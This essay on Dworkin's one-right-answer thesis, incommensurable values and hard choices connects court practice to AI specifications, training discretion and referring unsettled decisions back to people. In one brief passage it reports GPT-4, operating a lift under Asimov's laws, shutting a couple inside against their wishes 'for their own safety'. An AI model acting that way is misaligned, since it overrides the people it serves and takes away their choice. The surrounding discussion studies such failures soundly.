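1. He collects the settled law, including the ban, the town's other park rules, and past decisions about bicycles and wheelchairs.
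2. He works out political theories that could justify this body of law. One might be that park rules protect walkers from danger, and another that they protect a place of rest from commerce and machines.
3. He checks how well each theory fits, which means how much of the settled law a believer in the theory would have enacted.
4. He asks which theory is better as political morality, meaning which comes closer to the rights that people really have.
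5. He decides the case as the best theory requires. A slow, harmless robot may cross the park on the first theory but not on the second.

In *Law's Empire* (1986), Dworkin compares judges to novelists who take turns writing the chapters of one book. Each must write a chapter that fits the earlier ones and makes the whole novel as good as possible. Legal Planet's *Dworkin Does Dallas* (2013) praises this combination of freedom and constraint but questions how useful it is.

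Hercules removes ignorance from the problem, just as the story of P and Q does. Dworkin claims that in a developed legal system there is nearly always a right answer to find, even if real judges sometimes miss it.

### Why vague words needn't leave gaps

In *No Right Answer?*, Dworkin (1978) imagines a statute that makes "sacrilegious contracts" invalid. Tom and Tim sign a contract on a Sunday, Tim backs out, and Tom sues. The community is divided about whether signing on a Sunday is sacrilegious, and few of the legislators thought about the question.

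Lawyers treat "invalid" as meaning "not valid", and they don't talk as though a third category already exists for contracts like Tom's. Dworkin accepts that a legislature could create one, for example by making contracts "inchoate" when the younger party is between 16 and 20 and leaving judges free to enforce them or not. *Deconstructing Dworkin's 'One-Right-Answer' Thesis* (University of Oxford Faculty of Law, 2024) describes the logical argument against a third category as an important preliminary step. It can't be more than that, because even if there is no third category, it might still be neither true nor false that the contract is valid.

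The popular argument for that conclusion relies on vagueness:

1. "Sacrilegious" is vague, and a contract signed on a Sunday is a borderline case.
2. So it is neither true nor false that Tom's contract is sacrilegious.
3. Only the meanings of a statute's words determine its effect on the law.
4. So it is neither true nor false that Tom's contract is valid.

Dworkin rejects the third premise. Courts also use principles of interpretation, and these can produce a definite result from a vague word. For example, judges could treat a contract as sacrilegious only if the statement "this contract is sacrilegious" is true. All borderline contracts would then be valid, and Tom would win. Dworkin doesn't recommend this principle, but the example shows that step 4 doesn't follow from steps 1 and 2.

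One objection is that for some contracts it will be unclear whether "this is sacrilegious" is true or merely borderline. Dworkin replies that his opponent has sorted all such statements into true, false and neither. A statement in the last group isn't true, so the principle applies. This reply works against an opponent who thinks that the three groups have exact boundaries, but not against one who thinks that the boundaries are vague too, as supervaluationists do when they admit that "admissible" has borderline cases. Dworkin says that the remaining uncertainty is a problem for the theory of vagueness, not for his answer to it. He may be right, but the judge still has no verdict on these contracts.

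The legal philosopher Timothy Endicott presses this point in *Vagueness in Law* (2000). He imagines a law against music likely to cause serious distress to the neighbours, and a long line of people who have held outdoor parties, each with music imperceptibly quieter than the one before. The court should clearly convict the first organiser and acquit the last. But the purposes a judge might consult, such as letting the neighbours sleep without spoiling everyone's fun, are no more exact than the words "serious distress". Hart had similarly argued in 1961 that rules of interpretation are made of general words that also need interpreting, so they can reduce uncertainty but not remove it.

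Dworkin could insist that Hercules would find the exact volume at which guilt begins. He would then be accepting, like the epistemicist, a sharp boundary that no ordinary judge could locate. He has shown only that a vague word in a statute doesn't by itself prove that a legal question has no answer.

### A game about David Copperfield

Another reason to think Tom's case has no right answer is that competent lawyers could know all the facts and still disagree. If nobody can prove that the contract is valid, it seems that nothing could make it valid.

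Dworkin answers with a game in which scholars discuss Dickens's character David Copperfield as if he were real. Under strict rules, they may assert only what Dickens wrote or what follows from it, so many questions have no answer, such as whether David had an affair with his schoolfriend Steerforth. Under looser rules, they may assert whatever best explains what David says and does in the book. The question about Steerforth then probably has an answer, although good readers will disagree and neither side can prove its case. Each side has reasons that the other recognises as reasons. A visiting philosopher who claimed that no answer could be better than another would probably form his own view about Steerforth after listening for a while.

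Dworkin thinks law resembles the looser game. The comparison shows that an answer can be better supported than its rivals without being provable, but not that every question has such an answer. Dworkin himself gives an exception. If nothing in the novel bears on David's blood type, players should say neither that it was type A nor that it wasn't.

### Why ties should be rare

Dworkin expects the law to contain very few questions like the one about David's blood. His reasoning in the 1978 article is roughly this:

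1. A claim about the law is true if the best justification of the settled law supports it more than it supports the opposite claim.
2. One justification is better than another if it fits the settled law better or, when they fit equally well, if it is morally better.
3. A modern legal system contains so many settled rules and decisions that two theories will hardly ever fit them equally well.
4. Two theories that did fit equally well would hardly ever be morally equal too. For a utilitarian, for instance, they would have to produce exactly the same balance of pleasure over pain.
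5. So cases with no right answer are extremely rare.

Steps 3 and 4 make it plausible that exact ties are rare, but the rarity of ties is not evidence about how often two theories are incommensurable, as P and Q seem to be. More law may make incommensurability more common, since it can add considerations on both sides.

Dworkin partly accepts this. He says it is hard to see how two conceptions of equal respect could be tied in a moral theory based on a right to equal concern and respect. If a case has no right answer on such a theory, he says, the reason must be some "more problematic type of indeterminacy or incommensurability". He leaves it to his opponents to show that this occurs.

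### The shortest and most romantic novel

The legal philosopher John Finnis thinks incomparability occurs in every hard case. *Natural Law and Legal Reasoning* (Finnis 1990) compares Hercules's task to a search for the American novel that is "most romantic and shortest". The search would be easy if one novel came first on both counts, and a legal case wouldn't be hard if one answer had both the best fit and the best moral justification. In a hard case the two criteria rank the answers differently, and Hercules's superhuman powers don't help him choose. Finnis still thinks that many answers are wrong and that a good judge rejects them, but several may remain that are not wrong.

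The way of combining the criteria matters. Suppose, for example, that Theory A fits 912 of 1,000 settled decisions, while Theory B fits 905 but is morally better.

| How the judge combines fit and morality | Which theory wins |
|---|---|
| Morality only breaks exact ties in fit | A |
| The morally best theory that fits at least 900 decisions | B |
| The morally best theory that fits at least 910 decisions | A |
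| Weigh fit against morality | Depends on the weights |

Dworkin's 1978 article suggests the first method, but that method would let fit with one more past decision outweigh any amount of injustice. Finnis finds a threshold of adequate fit in Dworkin's other early work, and objects that Dworkin never says where it lies. If judges had to choose the threshold by asking which one best fits and justifies legal practice, they would already need to know how much fit is enough. Finnis says that by the time of *Law's Empire*, Dworkin had replaced the threshold with talk of balance. Finnis thinks that without a scale that measures both criteria, telling judges to balance them can only mean telling them to consider everything relevant and then choose.

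Finnis is right that conflicting criteria can leave answers unranked, but he is too quick to conclude that they always do. If Theory B fitted only 300 decisions and was barely better morally, Theory A would rank higher on any reasonable weighting of the two criteria. Luban (1990) makes a similar reply in *Incommensurable Values, Rational Choice, and Moral Absolutes*, agreeing with Finnis that values are incommensurable but denying that this always makes a choice undecidable.

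One problem is that Finnis uses "incommensurable" very broadly. Koons quotes an article in which Finnis and two co-authors call a beach holiday and a mountain holiday incommensurable because each has some appeal that the other lacks. Almost any two options meet that condition, including many that people rank easily, such as a week on a perfect beach and a wet afternoon on a mountain. So Finnis needs a further argument that the answers in a particular case are too evenly matched for any reasonable weighting to settle it.

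The philosopher J. L. Mackie had raised related doubts in 1977, suggesting that two theories might be equally good or that there might be no way to rank them. Mackie also denied that there are objective moral values, so he thought Dworkin's appeal to morality would make the law depend partly on each judge's own outlook. Dworkin concedes that a moral sceptic will see no use in the moral test, and that any case with no answer on fit alone will then have no answer. His thesis about law therefore depends on a thesis about morality that his article doesn't try to prove.

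### Who has to prove what

Dworkin thinks that his opponents also need to supply an argument. They can't point to examples in the law reports, because every opinion and every dissent there argues that one side has the better case. Anyone who says that neither side has the better case disagrees with all of these judges and needs a reason. In later work Dworkin made this point by distinguishing uncertainty from indeterminacy. Someone who can't tell which side is stronger should say that she is uncertain. The claim that neither side is stronger is a verdict on the arguments, and it needs as much support as any other verdict.

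This point also applies to the deciders, whose failure to rank P and Q after years of thought doesn't by itself show that there is no ranking. But the small improvement argument is the kind of argument Dworkin asks for. If a judge thinks neither side has the better case, and still thinks so after finding one more minor precedent for Tom, she has some reason to believe the two cases are unranked, though Regan would say the judge is only unsure.

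Dworkin also needs an argument for his own view, and the way lawyers talk doesn't provide one. Advocates are paid to say that the law favours their clients, and judges have to justify taking property from one person and giving it to another. Both would probably write the same way whether or not every case had a right answer. Earl and Gray each wrote as if the law required his own conclusion, though at most one of them was right.

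Hart makes a similar reply in a postscript to *The Concept of Law*, which his editors published in 1994, after his death. He distinguishes the ritual language of the courtroom from what judges say on reflection. Oliver Wendell Holmes, Benjamin Cardozo and Lord Reid, among the most admired judges in America and Britain, all said that judges sometimes have to make law. Hart agrees that judges facing a new case look for principles behind the existing law. But different principles often support different results, and unless the law also contains a ranking of its principles, the judge will still eventually have to choose between them.

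Dworkin had also objected that discretion is undemocratic, because unelected judges make law, and unfair, because they apply that law to past acts. Hart answers that legislatures delegate limited powers all the time and can usually overrule a court. He adds that the losing party can't have relied on settled law if none existed. These replies make discretion easier to accept, but they don't show how often judges need it, since a legal system could have a right answer in every case even if discretion were harmless.

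### What carries over to values in general

Dworkin's reply about vagueness also works outside law, since people's other values may settle a choice even when a word like "enjoyment" doesn't clearly apply. His principle for borderline contracts carries over less well. A court can treat every contract as valid unless it is true that the contract is sacrilegious, because the legal system has the authority to adopt such a default. The deciders could also adopt a default, but the relevant values don't favour choosing P unless it is true that Q is better over choosing Q unless it is true that P is better. Adopting either default would settle the choice without making the chosen future any better.

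The argument about ties carries over least of all. It relies on a large body of settled law, and Dworkin accepts that two theories may well fit equally in an immature legal system with few settled rules. People have many settled judgements about friendship, pain and early death, but none about senses that nobody has had, so they are like the scholars asked about David Copperfield's blood. Even someone who agrees with Dworkin about American and British law should therefore expect more questions about Q than about ordinary futures to have no right answer.

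Finnis describes how a community can create an answer that didn't exist before. Driving at more than ten miles an hour kills people, and he thinks reason alone can't determine whether the speed is worth the deaths. A community could keep to a limit of ten without making a mistake. But once it has accepted faster traffic, someone who drives at sixty can't fairly accuse another driver of negligence merely for exceeding ten. The community's decision gives its members a standard for judging one another's conduct.

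## What courts' methods offer an AI

Judges have to deal with hard cases whether or not Dworkin is right that such cases have answers. When the law seems not to settle a case, some legal systems have let judges say so, some have told them to ask the legislature, some have forbidden them to refuse a decision, and some have made their decisions binding on later courts. Each approach has a counterpart in AI design.

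### Saying that the law gives no answer

In 1994 the United Nations General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The court answered in *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996) that this would generally break the laws of war, but that it "cannot conclude definitively" whether it would be lawful in extreme self-defence, with the survival of a state at stake. The judges split seven to seven on the paragraph containing these conclusions, which passed on President Bedjaoui's casting vote.

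The seven judges who voted against the paragraph disagreed with one another. Judges Weeramantry and Koroma thought the law already banned every use of the weapons. Judge Guillaume thought a state could use them as its last means of survival. Judge Fleischhauer shared that view but voted for the paragraph. So the paragraph may reflect a divided court more than a gap in the law. It also mentions both the state of the law and the facts available to the Court, so a reader can't tell whether better evidence would have produced an answer.

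Judge Vereshchetin defended the paragraph by arguing that the Court was giving advice, not resolving a dispute, so its job was to report the law even if the law was inconclusive. Vice-President Schwebel thought that a court with no opinion on so serious a question should have declined to answer.

The judges also disagreed about what their silence meant. Bedjaoui insisted that nobody should read it as permission. Guillaume argued that states may act as they think fit where the law is silent, and concluded that the Court had implicitly accepted nuclear deterrence.

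An AI that only gives advice could follow the Court and report that the deciders' values don't rank P and Q. It should also say what ought to happen in the meantime. Otherwise, anyone who has already begun work on Q could argue, as Guillaume did, that people may do whatever nobody has ruled out.

### Asking the legislature

The leaders of the French Revolution wanted judges only to apply the law. *Approaches to Statutory Interpretation and Legislative History in France* (Germain, 2003) traces their distrust of judges to the old royal courts, which had issued general rulings and fought the king's reforms. In 1790 the National Assembly told judges to refer questions about a law's meaning to the legislature, a procedure known as the *référé législatif*.

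The record of the debate, Barnave, Bouchotte and colleagues' *Discussion de l'article 12 du nouveau projet sur l'ordre judiciaire*, shows that some deputies foresaw the trouble. Prieur wanted to forbid judges to interpret a law or to rule on any case it hadn't foreseen, arguing that a judge who rules without a law makes one. Garat answered that this assumed perfect legislation and would paralyse justice. Fréteau cited a 1534 law that condemned some thieves, including women, to the torture of the wheel. Judges had used interpretation to avoid applying it, and he warned that if they no longer could, the accused would spend a long time in prison. The Assembly left out Prieur's ban but told judges to consult the legislature whenever they thought it necessary.

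Fréteau was right about the prisons. Azéma, in *La place et le rôle de la jurisprudence de l'ancien droit*, reports that by 1793 the national court of review was annulling decisions that kept people locked up until the legislature passed a new law. The procedure also prolonged disputes, and within a few years people feared that legislators would interfere with the courts. The procedure ended in 1837. Germain explains that the legislature lacked the independence to resolve disputes that had already begun, and its answers risked being political.

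An AI that stopped to ask people whenever its instructions didn't cover a case would cause similar problems. People would have to answer many questions, often knowing who would gain from the answer, and others might suffer while waiting for it. France now has a more selective procedure. Since 1991, a lower court may ask the highest court for an opinion on a question that is both new and seriously difficult. The opinion isn't binding, so the lower court must still decide for itself.

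### Being forbidden to refuse

By contrast, Article 4 of the Civil Code of 1804 allows the state to prosecute a judge who refuses to decide on the pretext that the law is silent, obscure or insufficient (original text in Criminocorpus, *Le Code civil*, 2023). Article 5 forbids judges to lay down general rules, and they must also give reasons based on a legal text. Germain notes that French courts applied the code even to car accidents, which nobody could have foreseen in 1804, by using a clause about harm caused by things.

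Article 4 requires a judge to reach a decision, whether by finding an answer in the law or by creating one, so it doesn't imply that the law always contains an answer. A self-driving car in traffic must similarly make a decision whether or not an answer already exists.

The limit in Article 5 is harder for an AI to copy, because an AI that gives a million people the same answer has in effect made a general rule, even if each answer mentions only one person. The limit proved weak even in France, because after 1837 the highest court's interpretations gained an authority comparable to legislation, as Azéma describes.

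### Building on earlier decisions

In common-law countries, such as England and the United States, a court's decision can bind later courts. Caputo's *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that AI models resemble judges in these systems. A judge looks for a pattern in earlier cases, extends it to the new one, and gives reasons that later judges can use. A language model extends patterns in its training data to a new prompt, and Caputo compares its answer to a court's ruling. When several rules fit the earlier cases equally well, judges choose among them using considerations such as justice or policy. Developers try to give models principles for making similar choices.

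Caputo pairs two theories of law with two ways of aligning AI. Dworkin's theory, in which principles guide the reading of past decisions, goes with Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model with a written list of principles. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein's theory, in which lawyers reason by analogy between particular cases, goes with systems that consult a store of decided examples.

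The comparison with precedent works best for a store of examples. A model's answer isn't ordinarily a precedent, because it doesn't affect what the model tells the next person unless someone records and reuses it. Training data also lack the authority of case law. Judges follow earlier rulings because courts made them, whereas training data include whatever people happened to write. Neither source contains cases about senses nobody has had, so any analogy with Q would be weak.

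Most courts would also be troubled that, in the original Constitutional AI method, chance decides which of two conflicting principles counts on a given occasion. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) explain in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* that the model works from one randomly drawn principle each time it criticises or compares answers. If every principle on the list is equally likely to be drawn, a developer can give one of them more influence by writing it three ways, just as listing three versions of P favours P in a lottery.

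### How much discretion training leaves

During training, human or model annotators choose the better of two answers. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) call the annotators' freedom to choose "alignment discretion". To measure it, they sort the pairs of answers into three groups according to which answer, if any, each principle favours.

- *Consensus*: at least one principle favours an answer, and none favours the other.
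- *Conflict*: at least two principles favour different answers.
- *Indifference*: no principle favours either answer.

Annotators need discretion only when principles conflict or don't favor either answer. For example, if someone feels unwell, "take an aspirin" may be more helpful, while "see a doctor" follows a principle about referring people to experts.

Buyl and colleagues applied 21 principles to two safety datasets, Anthropic's and PKU-SafeRLHF, using GPT-4o to judge which answer each principle favoured. Principles conflicted in 15–20% of the pairs of answers. The researchers measured how often annotators chose against a consensus among the principles. They also used the conflicts to work out how each annotator ranked the principles, and measured how far each ranking was from the human one, on a scale from 0% (the same order) to 100% (the reverse order).

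| Annotator | Against consensus, Anthropic data | Against consensus, PKU data | Distance from human ranking, Anthropic data | Distance from human ranking, PKU data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 28.9% | 14.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward model built on Llama-3 8B | 21.8% | 13.6% | 14.3% | 15.9% |
| Llama-3 8B after training with reward models | 67.3% | 50.3% | 71.2% | 51.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% | 36.6% | 22.2% |

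The reward model learned people's priorities fairly well, but the language model didn't. Its distance from the human ranking was no better than 50%, the average for a random order. The test may explain part of the gap, because this kind of training teaches a model to write good answers, while the researchers measured how it compared two existing ones.

Buyl and colleagues call a choice arbitrary when it goes against a consensus among the principles, which is too harsh if GPT-4o misread a principle or the annotator relied on a good consideration that wasn't on the list. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) treats such choices as misreading or ignoring the text, and concludes that the principles developers write down can differ from the ones they enforce.

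The rate of conflict also doesn't show how often values leave a choice unsettled. Two principles can conflict even when one clearly matters more, as when the slightly more helpful answer is also cruel. The rate shows how often someone had to weigh principles against each other, and the datasets record only which answer was chosen.

### Testing written specifications

Developers have also written detailed specifications of how models should behave. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Sleight and colleagues looked for gaps in these specifications by generating over 300,000 requests that each forced a choice between two values. In one, a user wants a paragraph with no caveats, promising the company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs. The researchers put the requests to twelve models from four companies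 and scored how strongly each answer favoured each value. The models diverged substantially on more than 70,000 requests. The researchers designed the requests to be difficult, so this isn't the rate in ordinary use.

Zhang and colleagues then checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification. Three AI models voted on whether each answer complied, and one of them, OpenAI's o3, was also among the five being tested. On the requests where the five disagreed most, all five failed the check 9.7% of the time, compared with 0.7% where they disagreed least. When the researchers read through such cases, they found principles that contradicted each other. In other cases, very different answers all passed, so the specification gave no guidance on which was best. The three judges agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), often because they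 interpreted the same wording differently.

An experiment by He and colleagues shows how much can depend on interpretation. They told GPT-4 that it was operating a lift under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let humans come to harm. In the scenario, a couple wanted to go to the lobby during a lockdown for a deadly virus. GPT-4 responded by shutting the doors and keeping them in the lift for their own safety.

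The researchers also turned 56 principles from the constitution for Anthropic's Claude into rules, and asked five open models whether answers in real conversations complied. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half the conversations. They then tested two remedies from law. They told every model to read a rule the same way, for instance narrowly by its wording or broadly by its purpose, and they rewrote rules until different ways of reading them gave the same result. Both remedies reduced disagreement, although for some rules only a few of the ways of reading helped.

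Agreement doesn't show that the shared reading is right, since the rule "always choose P" would produce perfect agreement about P and Q. He et al. accept that ambiguity sometimes reflects a legitimate trade-off. If people's values permit either future, anyone who rewrites the rule to remove the disagreement is choosing between them, and should say so.

### Where the analogy breaks

Judges may use discretion because a public institution has given them authority. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, survey ways of using law to guide AI and say the advantages come mainly from law's public legitimacy. An AI that learned to reason like a judge wouldn't gain that legitimacy, since nobody would have appointed it. Kolt and colleagues present legal alignment as a minimum standard, not a complete solution. Obeying the law wouldn't settle the choice between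 P and Q if both futures were legal.

Judges also work slowly and under supervision. The first judge to rule on a delivery robot decides one case in one town. Other judges may disagree, an appeal court can compare their rulings, and the council can rewrite the ban. Buyl and colleagues point out that a model can use its discretion in the same way in millions of conversations as soon as a company releases it. If everyone uses the same model, there are no other rulings to compare with its own.

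The council can lift or tighten its ban next year, but people may be unable to reverse a choice of Q. Even if they could, anyone who heard an appeal would have lived in Q and might judge it by values they had acquired by living there.

### What an AI can borrow

Published reasons are still useful. An AI that chose P could report that any weight on familiarity from 0.4 to 0.6 was reasonable, that it used 0.6, and that Q would have won at 0.4. People could then see that the AI had used discretion, and they could challenge the weight. A formal duty to give reasons isn't enough, though. French courts have one, but Germain says their decisions are so brief that readers struggle to follow the reasoning. A model's explanation may also poorly reflect what produced its answer, so reviewers should check whether the weight it reports predicts its other decisions. Buyl and colleagues want training datasets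 to record discretionary choices and the reasons for them.

Narrow rulings limit the harm a bad decision can do. If an AI chooses P for one town because people there care most about living to know their great-grandchildren, it shouldn't conclude that familiarity deserves more weight everywhere.

Consistency matters most within a series of decisions for the same people, where it can stop them from trading P+ for Q and then Q for P. It matters less between towns, since one town can reasonably have P and another Q, and a thousand copies of an AI that all chose P would remove variety that people's values allow. But when people have equal claims to the same benefit, an AI that gives it to one person and refuses it to another should be able to explain the difference.

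Review takes time, so courts often suspend an order while the losing side appeals. An AI could similarly wait to carry out a decision until someone with the power to reverse it has read the reasons. Nobody could review millions of small choices this way, but reviewers could check a sample and correct the model when they found a bad pattern. Sampling wouldn't work for the choice between P and Q, because it is a single decision that has to be reviewed before anyone acts on it.

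## When an AI should refer the choice back to people

An AI that finds a choice unsettled can pick an option itself or hand the decision to people. Handing it over can make sense even when those people already know all the facts and still have no answer. If Chang is right about commitment, they can create a reason to choose Q by committing to new experience, which an AI can't do for them. Even if she is wrong, they have more authority than anyone else to decide how they will live, and an AI has only as much of that authority as they give it.

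Some unsettled choices also shape the people who make them. Kozlovski (2023), in *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, compares people facing ordinary decisions to detectives looking for the right answer, and people facing hard choices to authors writing the next line of their own story. Someone choosing between becoming a musician and becoming an accountant is partly deciding whether to put artistic pleasure before financial security. Kozlovski concludes that people who delegate such choices give up the power to shape who they are. The argument is persuasive for careers and marriages, but much less so for minor choices such as what to have for lunch.

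People can also mistake an AI's arbitrary pick for a judgment that one option is better. When they ask which future is better, they expect the AI to have reasons for its answer. If it picks P at random and recommends P without explanation, they will assume that the question had an answer and that everyone who wanted Q was mistaken.

*Hardwiring Hercules?* (Cox, 2026) describes a common reply to people who claim a right to a human decision. According to this "Better Decision Argument", they are entitled only to the better decision, whether a person or a machine makes it. The argument gives no reason to prefer the machine here, because neither P nor Q is the better decision. A machine might still follow a better procedure, for instance because nobody can bribe it.

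### Chang's proposal

Some technologists want machines to help people decide, but not to decide for them. In *Human in the Loop!*, a 2024 chapter, Chang thinks that no government could enforce this limit worldwide and that it comes too late, since banks' algorithms have decided for years who qualifies for a mortgage. She instead wants to make machines safer when they do decide for us. Engineers already keep a "human in the loop", for example by requiring a person to launch a weapon or by letting someone abort a strike. Chang also wants the machine to recognise when options are on a par and then, in a phrase that Wang quotes, to "halt its processing and await human input".

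She explains why the machine shouldn't toss a coin instead. If a chooser is uncertain, the options are incomparable, or a relevant word is vague, nothing about how the options compare forbids an arbitrary selection. But if the options are on a par, she thinks their parity never makes it permissible to toss a coin.

This makes referral depend on an unresolved philosophical dispute. If P and Q are hard to rank only because "better" is vague, Chang's argument would let an AI decide everyone's future by tossing a coin. The case for referral is stronger without this step, because people's authority over their own lives doesn't depend on which theory of hard choices is true. Chang's claim about uncertainty is also too general. A doctor who thinks one drug has a 70% chance of working and another a 30% chance shouldn't toss a coin between them.

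In a February 2025 talk reported in Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, Chang added that predicting a commitment is no substitute for making one. She argued that what people do in hard choices determines which values they have afterwards, so a machine that acts on a predicted commitment will serve values the person never took on.

In Cherwell's February 2026 interview *Ruth Chang*, the interviewer suggested that an AI that can't recognise hard choices would still do well in all the easy ones. Chang answered with the example of well-meaning parents who want their child to become a doctor, marry a particular girl and move to a particular city. None of this advice has to be bad, but a child who always followed it would become the person the parents wanted. An AI used by millions of people could push them all in the same direction.

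Wang objects that Chang doesn't say which kind of AI she means, or why AI must recognise hard choices when people have long accepted ordinary software that can't. Wang partly answers the second objection by noting that AI agents do more kinds of work than older software, with less supervision.

Chang's research group is trying to build such systems. *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes a one-year project that uses simplified models. In recruitment, the system would flag a hard choice to the hiring committee, whose members would say which values matter most. Their answer would also shape the algorithm's later decisions, so the committee wouldn't have to answer the same question repeatedly. But this turns a commitment about two candidates into a rule for later applicants, and Chang thinks people are free to withdraw a commitment whenever they like, so the system would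 have to keep checking that the committee still stands by its answer.

### Too many questions

Wang's main objection is that people often can't answer in time. A self-driving car that handed every hard choice to its driver would be useless and dangerous, and Wang expects similar trouble in automated trading, healthcare and war. The number of choices is a problem even without time pressure. If an AI met a million unsettled choices a day and each took a person one minute, answering them would take more than 2,000 people working eight hours a day.

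Someone who approves a referral every minute doesn't decide much. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) describes research on "meaningful human control", which concerns how much influence a person should have over an action and how aware of it she must be. The person approving referrals has influence but little awareness. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Crootof, Kaminski and Price want policymakers to regulate the whole system of person and machine, instead of carelessly adding a person to the machine.

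One solution is to ask people to choose the policy instead of deciding each case. In the research on donated livers, one possible rule ranks every patient in the country by medical urgency, minus a fixed penalty for distance from the donor's hospital. People choose the size of the penalty once, and the algorithm can then rank the patients whenever a liver arrives. Engineers could similarly ask the public how much time a car should add to a journey to reduce a risk to cyclists. Choosing a policy in advance doesn't help with options that nobody foresaw, so the policy also needs a fallback, such as having the car slow down and stop.

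### Which people, and how long to wait

Another objection to referral is that the people deciding have no answer either. They don't need one, because referral is meant to let those with authority choose, not to uncover a hidden answer. They may commit to one future, draw lots, or tell the AI to pick, in which case it acts with permission it lacked before.

It is harder to say which people should choose. A patient should choose her own treatment, and the council should choose between the library and the pool. They had the authority to decide before anyone involved an AI, so the AI can ask them. Other cases, such as military command, are less clear. The Faculty of Law also describes an early project, led by Goodman and involving Chang, to help senior British and American commanders recognise hard choices. A commander's decisions affect soldiers and civilians who have not committed to anything.

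No existing body has clear authority to choose between P and Q for everyone, including people not yet born. If the AI selects a panel to decide, its selection may determine which future is chosen. For example, if most people over fifty favour P and most younger people favour Q, a panel of retired judges will probably choose P and a panel of students Q. The AI should therefore leave the procedure to people too, and ask governments to agree on one before anybody knows which future the procedure would favour. They may fail to agree, and the theory of hard choices does not guarantee that a fair procedure exists.

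Waiting also does harm, as it did in France when prisoners had to wait for the legislature to interpret a law. Suppose a year of current life scores 4 at every permissible weight. A year in P or Q scores between 5.6 and 6.4, so a ten-year delay loses up to 24 points. If the AI picks P immediately, someone who gives familiarity a weight of 0.4 will judge P worse than Q by 0.8 points a year, or 240 points over three centuries.

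The delay doesn't remove that shortfall, because people may choose P themselves. It lets them make the choice, but some people die while waiting. A referral should therefore have a deadline. If both futures would become unavailable before anyone could answer, the AI should pick one, since either is better than losing both.

### The largest-loss rule

An AI needs a way to decide which unsettled choices are worth people's time. One possible rule has four steps.

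1. Discard every option that is worse than some other option on all permissible rankings.
2. For each remaining option, find how far it falls short of the best option on each permissible ranking. The biggest shortfall is that option's largest loss.
3. Take the option with the smallest largest loss. If that loss is small and people can reverse the act, pick the option and tell them that the alternatives were reasonable too.
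4. Otherwise, refer the choice.

Let V_w(A) be the value of option A on ranking w. The largest loss from A is the maximum, over all permissible w, of the highest V_w among the available options minus V_w(A). Decision theorists call a similar calculation "minimax regret" and use it when the chooser doesn't know which state of the world is actual. Here the largest loss measures how strongly someone with a permissible ranking could object to choosing A. Under the rule, the AI also checks whether people can reverse the act, because its scores may be wrong.

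In Wang's example, a traveller is choosing between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona. Suppose Lisbon is €100 cheaper, and she could reasonably value seeing Gaudí's buildings in Barcelona at anything from €70 to €130. Either choice could then leave her up to €30 worse off than the other. She can cancel the booking free of charge, so the AI may choose for her. If it books trips for a million such travellers, it should choose at random for each of them, or it will send them all to the same city.

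The AI should refer the choice between P and Q back to people. The largest loss from choosing either future is 0.8 points a year. The better future on a given ranking improves on present life by at most 2.4 points, so someone could reasonably object that the AI had given up a third of the possible improvement, for everyone and for centuries. People may also be unable to reverse the choice.

Kozlovski argues that the stakes can't determine what people should delegate to AI, because people already let it trade stocks and decide who gets a loan. The rule is consistent with this, since it applies only when values don't settle the choice. An investor who wants only the highest return can rank her options by that measure, however much money is at stake. But Kozlovski's concern about authorship reveals a gap in the rule. It would let an AI pick a baby's name from the parents' list, because they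 can change the name later. People should be able to reserve such choices for themselves, however small the loss.

The rule's main weakness is that it compares losses across different rankings. A ranking has no natural unit, and changing the units changes the answer, as the table shows for P and Q.

| Scale | Largest loss from P | Largest loss from Q |
|---|---|---|
| The two weights add up to 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
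| A point of familiarity always counts as 1 | 2 | 1.33 |
| A point of new experience always counts as 1 | 1.33 | 2 |

All three scales describe the same permissible rankings. If the AI may pick whenever the loss is below 1.5, it may pick either P or Q under the first scale, Q under the second (reversibility aside), and P under the third.

Measuring each loss as a share of the possible improvement avoids this problem, because the share is a third on every scale. But if the traveller's best trip is worth €90 more to her than staying at home, her €30 loss is also a third, so a loss on a holiday gets the same score as a loss to the future of humanity. Comparing the loss with something outside the choice, such as the trouble of answering a question, works better. The AI can check whether, on any permissible ranking, avoiding the loss would be worth an hour of the person's time. This still assumes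 that an hour matters about equally on every ranking, but that is a safer assumption than any exact exchange rate between familiarity and new experience. The AI can't apply the rule if the rankings only put options in order, without showing how far apart they are.

### What a good referral contains

When an AI refers a choice back to people, it should explain that the choice is unsettled, not merely uncertain, and that more research won't help. If it says only that it "isn't sure", they will reasonably ask it to keep researching.

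The AI should also list the options that lose on every permissible ranking, such as leaving life as it is now, so that people don't waste time on them.

For the remaining options, the AI should state in its referral which weights lead to each ranking. P comes first for anyone who gives familiarity more than half the weight, and Q for anyone who gives it less. The AI should explain in ordinary language what a weight means, for example how many years of familiar life a person would give up for a new sense. It should also say why it excluded weights outside the range, since people may reject its reasons.

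### What developers have published

OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement where their instructions don't cover a situation, but must stay faithful to human intent and oversight. One of the Spec's five values is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

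*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the passage closest to the problem of P and Q. OpenAI warns that a model undermines human agency if it privately decides what a person "really" wants or "what future society should choose". A model may consider how a user would respond to new information or more time to think, and may help the user reflect, but it must not treat its prediction as "a decision the user has already made". This is close to Chang's point about predicted commitments. Mowshowitz complains that many of the spec's new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases.

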